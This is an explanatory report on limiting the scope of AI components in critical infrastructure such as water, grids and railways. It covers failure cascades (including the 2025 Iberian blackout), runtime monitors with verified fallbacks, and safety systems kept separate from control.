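# Limiting the scope of AI components in critical infrastructure so that failures do not spread

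## What AI does in infrastructure control, and what limiting its scope means

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply, railways, roads and air traffic control. Conventional automation has run much of their equipment for decades. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It forecasts demand, schedules pumps and advises on train traffic, and in some places it opens valves or buys power without human approval. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is building the safeguards. They point out that a model that fails at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can leave people without power or water.

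This AI can be built as many narrow components with firm boundaries between them, or as one system that controls the whole network. The case for narrow components is that every component will fail sooner or later, and a boundary limits how much fails with it. A small component is also easier to test, and operators can more easily manage without it for a day. The case for central control is that the parts of a network depend on each other, so a controller with data from all of them can avoid conflicts and waste that no local controller could detect. Isolation can also be dangerous, because an isolated zone cannot draw on its neighbours in an emergency.

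### From sensors to planning

Operational technology means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a water tank, a sensor measures the level, a controller compares the reading with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator, here the pump motor, does the physical work. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next decision. A pump that runs from midnight to 5 a.m. regardless of the water level is an open loop. In manual mode, people control the equipment entirely.

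Large operators stack many such loops under layers of supervision. The Purdue model, usually used to describe these layers, numbers them as levels from 0 at the equipment to 5 in the head office. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies matched AI uses to these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

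| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Mostly a source of data for training models and detecting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or site | A compact, pre-trained model that flags odd readings or helps to hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software through which operators watch and command a process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
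| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of operating data, systems that manage a site or region | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Company planning and office networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of plant and office data |

Where a decision should be made depends largely on how quickly it is needed. An overheating pump has to stop within seconds, and a controller beside it can stop it even when the connection to the control room is down. A distant computer adds transmission delay and another link that can fail. CISA warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that supervision from the cloud can add further delay. Decisions that look hours ahead are better suited to a central system, which has time to compute and is usually the only place with all the necessary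 data. Tomorrow's pumping plan, for example, depends on the weather, the price of electricity and the level in every tank. Planning studies allow even more time. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for decisions about new grid connections.

### Which kinds of AI, and where they already run

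Most AI systems close to the equipment are predictive models. They take in measurements and return a number or a category, such as tomorrow's demand, the right chemical dose, or whether a bearing is wearing out. A large language model takes in text and generates text. Its output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Some of those answers are plausible but false. An agent acts on an output, for example by running another program, and often uses a language model to choose the next step.

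Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. For example, California ISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which a language model helps check requests for planned maintenance. Agents may also be used outside the office, though. *Enline* (2026), from the European electricity industry association Eurelectric, describes an agent that runs a control room's analysis programs and briefs the operators on the results.

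How much damage an AI component can do depends more on whether it advises or acts than on the kind of model it uses. A simple predictive model that drives a valve has more power over the physical world than a language model that drafts reports. Three systems in service show the range from advising to acting.

In Switzerland, AI activates balancing energy for the national grid. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they diverge, the grid operator Swissgrid activates balancing energy that market participants have offered. Because the whole grid shares one frequency, this fairly fast decision is made centrally. Steiner, a Swissgrid communication manager, writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the company's "Optimizer" began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took too much time.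 Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results, but since they check after the autopilot has acted, they can only shorten an error, not prevent it.

AI also controls treatment at the water plants of K-water, South Korea's state water company, which puts the number of plants at 43. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes automatic control of eight treatment processes, from the intake valve to the ozone dose, with a new analysis every one to five minutes. For coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, then predicts and sets the dose. Operators who worked from laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than 30 minutes to respond to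 a sudden change. The software uses ordinary predictive models, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. All these figures are the company's own. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) visited the Hwaseong plant in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) likewise reported that AI ran its inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use.

On German railways, the AI only advises dispatchers. In *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, Zieger and Richta (2025) describe a tool that their employer, the national rail infrastructure company, runs alongside its central control system. The tool proposes changes to a train's track or to the order of trains. A dispatcher accepts or rejects each proposal, and a signal setter carries out the accepted ones. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the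 tool serves four corridor regions, with more planned for 2027.

Machine learning has an unusually small role in ADA-PMB. A conventional mathematical optimiser has 60 seconds to find the plan with the least delay. A trained model predicts speed profiles for some trains, which the optimiser can use as hints about where to search or ignore. A bad hint therefore mostly slows the search. Since the tool discards any plan that is not provably within 10% of the best possible one, the likely result is that it makes no recommendation for that minute. DB InfraGO did not want machine learning to make the plan because the company must treat all train operators equally and could not easily explain or prove the choices of a black box.

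Dispatchers overruled about three in ten of the tool's recommendations on merging trains around Frankfurt. Richta (2025) counted 7,183 that they followed and 3,048 that they did not, but these counts do not show which decisions were better.

Dutch grid operators also use AI for advice. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool used by eight senior operators at TenneT. It proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, and the operators make every decision and carry out every action themselves. One obstacle to giving AI more authority is the lack of records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought that few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why.

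### Five dimensions of scope

A component's scope has five dimensions that can vary separately, so it can be narrow in one and broad in another. Its task is what it computes. Its territory is the part of the physical network that its outputs affect. Its authority ranges from giving advice, through acting within fixed limits, to acting freely. Its connections are the data feeds and other systems it exchanges information with. Its shared suppliers are whatever it relies on in common with other components, such as a model, cloud service, contractor or source of updates.

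An operator who asks only whether an AI system is narrow could answer yes for all three of the following, though they differ in how much they cover and what they can control. The Swiss Optimizer performs a single task across a whole country. ADA-PMB monitors areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day but cannot change a signal. The city of Daejeon announced full operation of AI coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. That software handles one chemical at one plant, but it doses drinking water directly.

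A component's connections are easy to expand by accident. A pump scheduler that reads its own tank level can run inside a single network boundary. Adding an electricity price feed and a maintenance login for the vendor gives it two outside connections without changing its task.

Shared suppliers are harder to notice because a diagram of the control network may not show them. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, names BizData as the leader of the plant's chemical dosing work and as heavily involved in its pump scheduling. It does not indicate that the two systems share code. If they did, a single faulty update could disable both, however well the plant had separated them. Pendleton and colleagues see a similar concentration nationally, with AI investment going to a handful of companies.

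### Three ways to arrange control

An invented water utility, called the example utility, illustrates the alternatives. It has four zones, each using an average of 400 cubic metres of water an hour. Each zone has a tank that holds 4,000 cubic metres, of which the lowest 1,000 are an emergency reserve, and pumps that can deliver up to 600 cubic metres an hour. All four zones draw on one source, which yields at most 2,000 cubic metres an hour. In each zone, an AI pump scheduler makes a new plan every hour for the next 24 hours, and a conventional local controller switches the pumps accordingly. The scheduler must keep costs down while keeping the tank between its minimum and maximum levels, which *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling*, by Islam, Yao and colleagues, describes as the standard task.

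Suppose the utility replaced the four schedulers with a central controller that receives all the data and sets every pump. It could stagger the pumping so that the zones together never draw more than the source can supply, but an error in it could reach all four zones in the same hour.

With independent local controllers, each scheduler considers only its own tank, and a failed scheduler directly affects only one zone. But the schedulers can still cause a shortage when all of them are working correctly. Electricity is often cheapest at night, and if the price drops at midnight, all four may start their pumps at full rate and demand 2,400 cubic metres an hour from a source that can supply only 2,000.

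The third arrangement keeps the local controllers and adds a coordinator, which sets limits, prices or setpoints for them but doesn't operate any equipment. It could cap each of the four zones at 500 cubic metres an hour during the cheap period, so that their combined limit equals what the source can supply. If the coordinator fails, the four local schedulers still work, provided someone has decided in advance which limits they should then follow.

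German rail dispatching has the same problem at the borders between areas. The optimisation problem grows faster than the area it covers, so DB InfraGO has to divide the network and run several copies of ADA-PMB. Zieger and Richta give an example with two neighbouring areas. The copy in area A lets one train overtake another, but the copy in area B still plans with the old order and keeps an oncoming train waiting far too long. Once A passes on its new order, B's next plan handles the meeting better. The copies exchange results about trains that cross the border, without a coordinator. This does not guarantee the best plan for both areas together, and it may take several runs to settle.

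### How an AI component fails

The most obvious failure is a wrong output. Many experimental pump schedulers use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Islam and colleagues note that these schedulers can break tank limits in service even when their training took safety into account. A wrong output is dangerous because the local controller receives it as a valid schedule and carries it out.

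Silence means that no output arrives, because a program has crashed or a link has broken. A simple timer can detect it. The effect depends on the receiving equipment. If the example utility's pumps stop when the schedule stops, a full tank reaches its reserve after seven and a half hours of average demand. Continuing with the last command is no safer in general. Pumps stuck at 600 cubic metres an hour against a demand of 400 will overfill a three-quarters-full tank in five hours. NIST instead recommends a planned step down from full automation to a mode with more work for operators, and then to manual control.

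If a calculation takes too long, its answer may be out of date by the time it finishes. On a railway, trains move while the optimiser searches, so ADA-PMB compares each finished plan with the current situation before it displays anything. A pump schedule that arrives ten minutes late does little harm, but a command to a protective switch would be useless after the same delay.

Slow drift is the hardest failure to notice because nothing in the software changes. The model becomes less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data. Suppose a new housing estate raises one zone's demand from 400 to 440 cubic metres an hour, but the scheduler still forecasts 400. Its forecast is now too low by 960 cubic metres a day, almost the whole emergency reserve. The tank does not run down at once, because each hourly plan starts from the measured level and makes up the loss, often when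 electricity costs more. For months the only symptom may be a higher electricity bill. But in a hot week the pumps are already at full rate and have no spare capacity to make up the shortfall.

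## How one failure spreads to other parts of a system

When a pump scheduler has a bad forecast, the problem starts in its own zone and spreads to other zones only if something carries it there, such as water, electricity, data or a queue of requests. When one failure causes further failures, engineers call the chain a cascade. Most of the evidence on cascades comes from power grids with conventional equipment, and very little of it involves AI. It is still relevant to AI components because they act through the same pipes, wires and data links.

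### The routes a failure can take

When a part fails, its load shifts to the parts that remain. In a power grid this happens almost instantly, because electricity redistributes over the remaining lines without any human decision. If a line then carries too much, an automatic switch disconnects it to prevent damage, and its load shifts to other lines.

If pipes connected the example utility's four zones, a failure could spread between them, though more slowly than in a power grid. If the pumps in one zone failed, the other three zones would have to pump 1,600 cubic metres an hour between them, or 533 each, which is within their maximum of 600. If the pumps in a second zone also failed, the remaining two could deliver only 1,200. The first failure would do no visible harm, but it would use up spare capacity needed to absorb the second. Four full tanks could cover the shortfall for 30 hours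 before reaching their reserves. Power grids have far less storage, so their operators may have only seconds to respond.

A failure can also spread from one infrastructure to another that depends on it. Pumps and phone masts need electricity, and grid operators need telecommunications to control distant equipment. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes a blackout in which some switches in the communication network lost power and failed. Substations that relied on those switches then lost their control signals and failed too.

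Wrong data can spread without any equipment breaking. Suppose the example utility has a coordinator that divides the source's water among the zones, and a faulty meter reports a yield of 1,000 cubic metres an hour when the true figure is 2,000. The coordinator limits each of the four zones to 250. Since each zone uses 400, every tank loses 150 an hour, and a full tank falls to its reserve after 20 hours. The four schedulers are working correctly, but within limits based on a wrong reading. Power grids have a similar weak point in the state estimator, the software that works out the grid's current condition from its measurements. *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems* (Sami and Naeini, 2023) lists failed state estimators among the significant contributors to the North American blackouts of 2003 and 2011.

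Finally, many components may need the same server, radio channel or person at once. If an operator can handle 30 alarms an hour and normally receives 10, a disturbance that produces 90 in one hour leaves 60 waiting. With the usual 10 still arriving each hour, clearing the backlog takes another three hours, during which a zone with an unrelated problem also has to wait. Waymo's driverless taxis had this kind of problem during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when the cars sent remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation.

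In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because of something they share, such as a storm or a faulty software update, without one causing the next to fail. Barriers between components do not stop this kind of failure. In a control room it can be hard to tell from a failure that is spreading, because both set off several alarms within minutes.

### How far a failure spreads on average

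Suppose each failure causes on average *r* further failures. One initial failure then causes *r* failures in the next generation, *r*² in the one after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total, including the initial failure, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *r* = 0.9 it is 10. A small reduction in *r* therefore helps most when *r* is already close to 1. Lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from 10 to 5, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 only reduces the total from 1.25 to 1.11. At *r* = 1 or more the total has no limit, and on average a cascade continues until there are no components left to disable.

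Cascades vary widely around these averages. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, about 41% of initial failures cause no others even at *r* = 0.9. A few very long cascades account for much of the average.

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and several colleagues have estimated *r* from utilities' records of transmission line outages. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power*, used ten years of records from a North American utility. They grouped the outages by timing, regardless of cause. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, because operators usually complete their corrections within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new generation,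 because automatic protection usually finishes acting within a minute. They estimated *r* by dividing the number of outages in later generations by the number of outages that could have caused them.

The average *r* was 0.29, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one, but *r* rose as the cascades continued. The first generations of all the cascades contained 6,254 outages and the second generations 1,143, which gives an *r* of 0.18 for that step. It was 0.38 for the next step and eventually levelled off at roughly 0.75. At that value, an outage leads to an average of four in total, including itself. Cascades therefore become harder to stop as they grow, as in the water example, where the first failure used up the spare capacity. Dobson and Carreras concluded that reducing the spread in the early generations does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it later.

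Very long cascades are rare, but more common than they would be if *r* were constant. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) found that the probability of a cascade lasting exactly *k* generations is roughly proportional to 1/*k*³. About 0.5% of cascades last ten generations or more, but during storms 3.7% do.

Storms also show the main weakness of sorting outages by time, which is that separate failures with a shared cause can look like a cascade. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, analysed 14 years of outages at the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the north-western United States. They found an *r* of 0.55 in weather-related cascades and 0.13 in all others. Some of that difference is probably common-cause failure, as they warn.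 An average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise, so a storm can easily bring down several lines within an hour without any of them affecting the others. Their sorting may widen the gap further, because they classed a whole cascade as weather-related if even one outage in it had a weather code, and a long cascade has more chances to include one.

A cascade often skips the lines next to the failed one. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) set aside the 84% of cascades that stopped after one generation and measured how far the others moved at each step. In 60% of steps, the next outage was on neither the same line nor an adjacent one. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400. A boundary drawn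 closely around a failed line would not contain most of these jumps.

### Networks that depend on each other

Two networks that depend on each other can collapse much more abruptly than a single one. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), using a mathematical model of a power network and a communication network, each made up of points with random links between them. In the model, every power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the station for electricity.

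The calculation begins by removing a random share of the power stations along with their computers. Some of the remaining stations no longer have a path to the largest connected group, so the model counts them and their computers as failed. Losing those computers breaks links in the communication network and cuts off more computers, whose power stations fail in turn. Failures keep passing between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

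A single random network with an average of *a* links per point keeps a large connected group as long as more than 1/*a* of its points remain after the initial damage. For an interdependent pair of such networks, the threshold is 2.455/*a*. With four links per point, the single network can lose up to 75% of its points, and its connected group shrinks gradually towards zero as losses approach that limit. The pair can lose only about 39%, and at that limit the share of points still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none.

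Points with many links help a single network survive random failures. They help much less when two networks depend on each other, because a major hub in one may rely on a poorly connected point in the other and fail when that point fails.

The main criticism of the model is that it tracks only whether points are connected. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so losing one line can overload another far away without overloading the lines in between. This behavior is consistent with the long jumps in the outage records. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) argues that overly simple models of connections can mislead. It also disputes that links between networks are always dangerous. Digital controls make a grid dependent on communications, but they can also help operators contain a blackout.

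Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, kept the mutual dependence between the two networks but added power flow equations. Their control method first finds the failures that are unavoidable because equipment has lost its physical connection. It then redistributes the remaining power so that every communication point still connected has enough and no line overloads. In many of their scenarios, the result was close to the best possible.

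The thresholds in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much damage a real grid can take. The model's back-and-forth mechanism is more likely to apply to real systems, but only where each system stops as soon as it loses the other. A phone mast with a battery can run for a time after losing power, and a pump with a local controller can run without a data link.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

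More than 50 million people lost power when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, published the findings of a panel of 49 experts in March 2026. The panel's summary, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), traces the blackout to a combination of causes in conventional equipment and the rules for using it, and does not list AI among them. According to Enlit World, a Spanish government inquiry also ruled out a cyberattack.

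Large blackouts usually spread through overloaded lines, but the Iberian blackout spread through high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that swings back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

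Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose. The lines that had carried its output then carried less power, which raised the voltage further. Other plants disconnected to protect themselves from the high voltage, which raised it again in the same way.

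Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe. This left little margin, because plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth between regions. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which also pushed the voltage up. Because the voltage was low at moments during the swings, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Staff had to switch these reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

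The next two minutes went as follows. The plants' megawatt figures come from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine, the exact times of the separations from Modern Power Systems (2025), and the final losses from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | 317 MW |
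| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20.5 | The line to Morocco disconnects | |
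| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the grid collapses | 25,638 MW of demand in Spain, 5,900 MW in Portugal |

By 12:33:18 the grid was short about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, and six seconds later Spain and Portugal both blacked out. All the plants that had disconnected were in Spain. Portugal requires its wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically, and Bialek notes that it had no voltage problem of its own. It lost power because its grid was still connected to Spain's.

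The emergency response made the failure worse. When the grid's frequency drops, automatic load shedding disconnects customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so, as Bialek describes it, each round of disconnections raised the voltage and caused more plants to drop out. The load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed to correct low frequency, not high voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also stated that its defence systems could not isolate this kind of incident. The expert panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

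The failure stopped near the French border, where protective devices detected that the grids on either side were falling out of step and disconnected the lines between them. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), this kept the loss of synchronism from reaching deeper into Europe. France lost about 7 megawatts of demand and one nuclear plant. One likely reason the devices succeeded is that they did not have to identify the cause. Two grids can fall out of step for many reasons, and disconnecting them protects the healthy side in each case. The separation did not save Spain and Portugal, which became an island (a part of the grid that has to run on its own generation) and collapsed less than three seconds later.

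The blackout then disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. Power Magazine reports that voice communications also failed at local grid companies and power plants, which slowed the recovery. The national grid operators' systems kept working. The panel recommended that grid operators and major power plants have at least 24 hours of communications that do not rely on public networks. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

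The panel could not establish why most plants in the last group to disconnect before 12:33:18 did so. Common-cause failure may have contributed to the cascade, since plants with similar protection settings would disconnect together when exposed to the same overvoltage, even if none affected the others.

### Which boundaries interrupt which routes

Each kind of boundary works only against certain routes.

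| Route | Boundary that can interrupt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Load shifting to neighbours | Automatic switches or valves between zones | The failing zone loses its neighbours' help |
| Dependence on another infrastructure | Backup power, storage, and local controllers that can run without a data link | Batteries and tanks run out |
| Wrong data or commands | Filters on data connections, and a runtime monitor, a simple separate check that blocks an AI component's unsafe actions | A wrong value that looks plausible can pass |
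| Surge of requests | A limit on requests from each component, and a fallback controller that takes over while an answer is pending | The fallback may perform worse for as long as the queue lasts |
| Common cause | Different models, suppliers and update dates | Separate systems cost more to build and maintain |

A boundary that blocks one route can leave another open. The example utility's four schedulers could run on separate data networks and still overdraw their shared source at midnight. Valves between the zones would not stop a wrong limit sent by the coordinator.

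A boundary also has to act faster than the failure spreads. Sami and Naeini describe a slow first phase in many grid cascades, when shedding load or splitting the grid can still limit the damage, and then a rapid phase that leaves few options. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the collapse, too little time for staff to connect the remaining reactors by hand. The example utility has 30 hours of water in its tanks, which gives someone enough time to drive out and close a valve.

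## Limiting what an AI component may do, with independent checks and a fallback

The earliest place to stop a bad output is between the AI component and the equipment it controls. Stopping a wrong schedule before it reaches the pumps means that boundaries further out don't have to contain it. Engineers can add a check there by pairing a complex controller with a simple one that can overrule it. The complex controller runs the equipment most of the time, but safety depends on the simple parts, which are small enough to test thoroughly.

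### The proposal, the check and the fallback

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers now usually call the approach runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test and update complex controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous.

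The design has three parts. The high-performance controller, which today may be an AI component, works well but has no safety guarantee. The fallback controller is simpler and usually less efficient, but engineers have verified it. A runtime monitor selects which controller runs the equipment.

Each cycle starts when the AI component proposes an action, such as running a pump at full rate for the next minute. The monitor calculates the worst state the system could be in after that action, then tests whether the fallback controller, starting from that state, could still keep the system within its limits. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over, and the AI component regains control only when there is enough margin again.

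The monitor does not need to check whether the action is a good one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this using the example of a program that sorts a list. An unreliable sorting program is safe to use if a short check confirms that the result is in order and a slow, proven program can redo the work when it isn't. Control commands rarely allow such a check, because nobody can tell at the time whether a pump command is the best one. But engineers can often calculate whether the system could still recover after the command. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows all others.

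The Boeing 777 applies this principle with conventional software. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle, so that the secondary one can take over at any time.

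Sha lists three conditions for the design to work: faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, the fallback must run in time, and it must function correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could happen. An AI component that runs on the same computer as its monitor could violate the first two conditions just by using up the memory or processing time.

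Runtime assurance limits only authority, one of the five dimensions of scope. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. An operator can therefore install a more capable model without giving it more control over the equipment.

This design limits the AI component to states from which the fallback can provably recover. If engineers can prove recovery only for a small range of states, the AI component has little room to improve on the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to enlarge this range for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and switching between them as conditions change.

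### What a slower fallback costs

Suppose one zone of the example utility also has a small hilltop tank with its own booster pump. The tank must stay below 1,000 cubic metres. With the pump at full rate and almost no demand, it gains at most 4 cubic metres a minute. The fallback controller needs 5 minutes to stop the inflow, because it closes a valve slowly to avoid a pressure surge. The tank can gain 20 cubic metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 980 cubic metres.

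In general, the switching level is the upper limit minus the fastest possible rate of rise multiplied by the time the fallback needs. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank. If the level must stay above 200 cubic metres for firefighting and can fall by at most 6 cubic metres a minute when the pump is off, the lower switching level is 200 cubic metres plus 6 for each minute the fallback needs. The AI component can use only the range between the two switching levels.

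| Time the fallback needs | Upper switching level (m³) | Lower switching level (m³) | Range left for the AI component (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 980 | 230 | 750 |
| 30 minutes | 880 | 380 | 500 |
| 60 minutes | 760 | 560 | 200 |
| 80 minutes | 680 | 680 | 0 |

The AI component saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap and letting the level fall when electricity is expensive, so narrowing the range of allowed levels reduces the savings. If the fallback takes 80 minutes, for instance because someone has to drive to the site, the AI component could not safely be in control at any tank level.

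Uncertainty reduces the range further. If the level sensor can be wrong by 10 cubic metres, the upper switching level must drop from 980 to 970. If the monitor also reads the sensor only once every 5 minutes, the tank could gain 20 cubic metres between readings, so the switching level must drop to 950.

These figures must come from the equipment, not from the AI component's forecast, because the monitor exists for cases where the forecast is wrong. They also go out of date. If the utility installs a stronger pump that can raise the level by 6 cubic metres a minute, a monitor still set to 980 could let the tank reach 1,010.

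### Separate sensors and separate logic

A monitor that shares a part with the controller it checks can fail at the same time as the controller. Suppose the water in the hilltop tank rises towards its limit once a year, and half the time this happens because the scheduler's level sensor reads too low. If an emergency cut-off has its own sensor and fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the tank would overflow about once a century. If the cut-off used the scheduler's sensor, it would miss every case caused by that sensor, and the tank would overflow about once every two years.

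Industrial safety systems avoid this by duplicating the whole chain. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in plants such as refineries and chemical works. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the plant, such as a shut-off valve. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit. For the hilltop tank, this could be a float switch near the top that cuts the pump's power directly. The abrupt stop might cause the pressure surge that the fallback controller avoids, but the switch would work even if every computer at the utility had failed.

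Keeping protection separate from control also keeps it small enough to verify. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, use the Canadian nuclear plant at Darlington as an example. Its safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code, while its control system had hundreds of thousands. Verification effort grows much faster than program size, so mathematical proof can be feasible for the safety systems but not for the control system. Canadian rules require complete separation of the two. Wassyng and colleagues report that manufacturers, not regulators, are pressing to relax this principle.

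An AI component widens this gap because its behaviour depends on parameters learned in training, which engineers cannot check line by line. Using a second AI component as the monitor would lose most of the benefit, and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises against using language models for safety decisions. Adding identical copies does not help much either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, notes that such copies remain vulnerable to shared design faults and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

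Railways have used independent protection for well over a century in the form of interlockings, which control the points and signals in an area. Before an interlocking clears a signal, it checks that the points are locked in the right position, that the track ahead is free and that no conflicting route is set. If a planner requests two routes that cross, the interlocking rejects the second one, whatever the reason for the request. This is why a railway can allow an AI component to influence the order of trains without proving that the component is safe. If a dispatcher accepted a bad recommendation from Germany's ADA-PMB, it could delay trains, but the interlocking would still prevent conflicting routes from being set.

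An interlocking does not make traffic run well, and it adds delays. When a track detector fails, the interlocking treats the track as occupied and holds the trains. Railways accept these delays because a stationary train is usually safe.

### Google's cooling controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is one of the earliest detailed accounts of AI directly controlling industrial equipment. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling plants of Google's data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the AI apply them itself.

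Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to the cloud. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough certainty, checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators, and chose the most efficient. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions again against its own limits before carrying them out, so a fault in the cloud software could not remove the local limits.

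These two layers of checks were among eight safety mechanisms. Others included continuous monitoring, an automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation, and a smooth handover that prevented sudden changes to the equipment. Operators could end AI control at any time and return to the conventional rules on site. The companies also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

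Even within that range, cooling efficiency was 12% higher when the system started than before AI control, and about 30% higher nine months later. Gamble and Gao attributed the improvement to additional data and expected to widen the limits as the technology matured. In 2022, a team from DeepMind and Google reported smaller savings, about 9% and 13%, from trials at two commercial facilities outside Google's data centres.

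The savings figures come from the companies themselves. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the checks rejected an action or the fallback took over. Their results are therefore good evidence that an AI component can save energy within firm limits, but weak evidence about how well those limits hold when the component fails.

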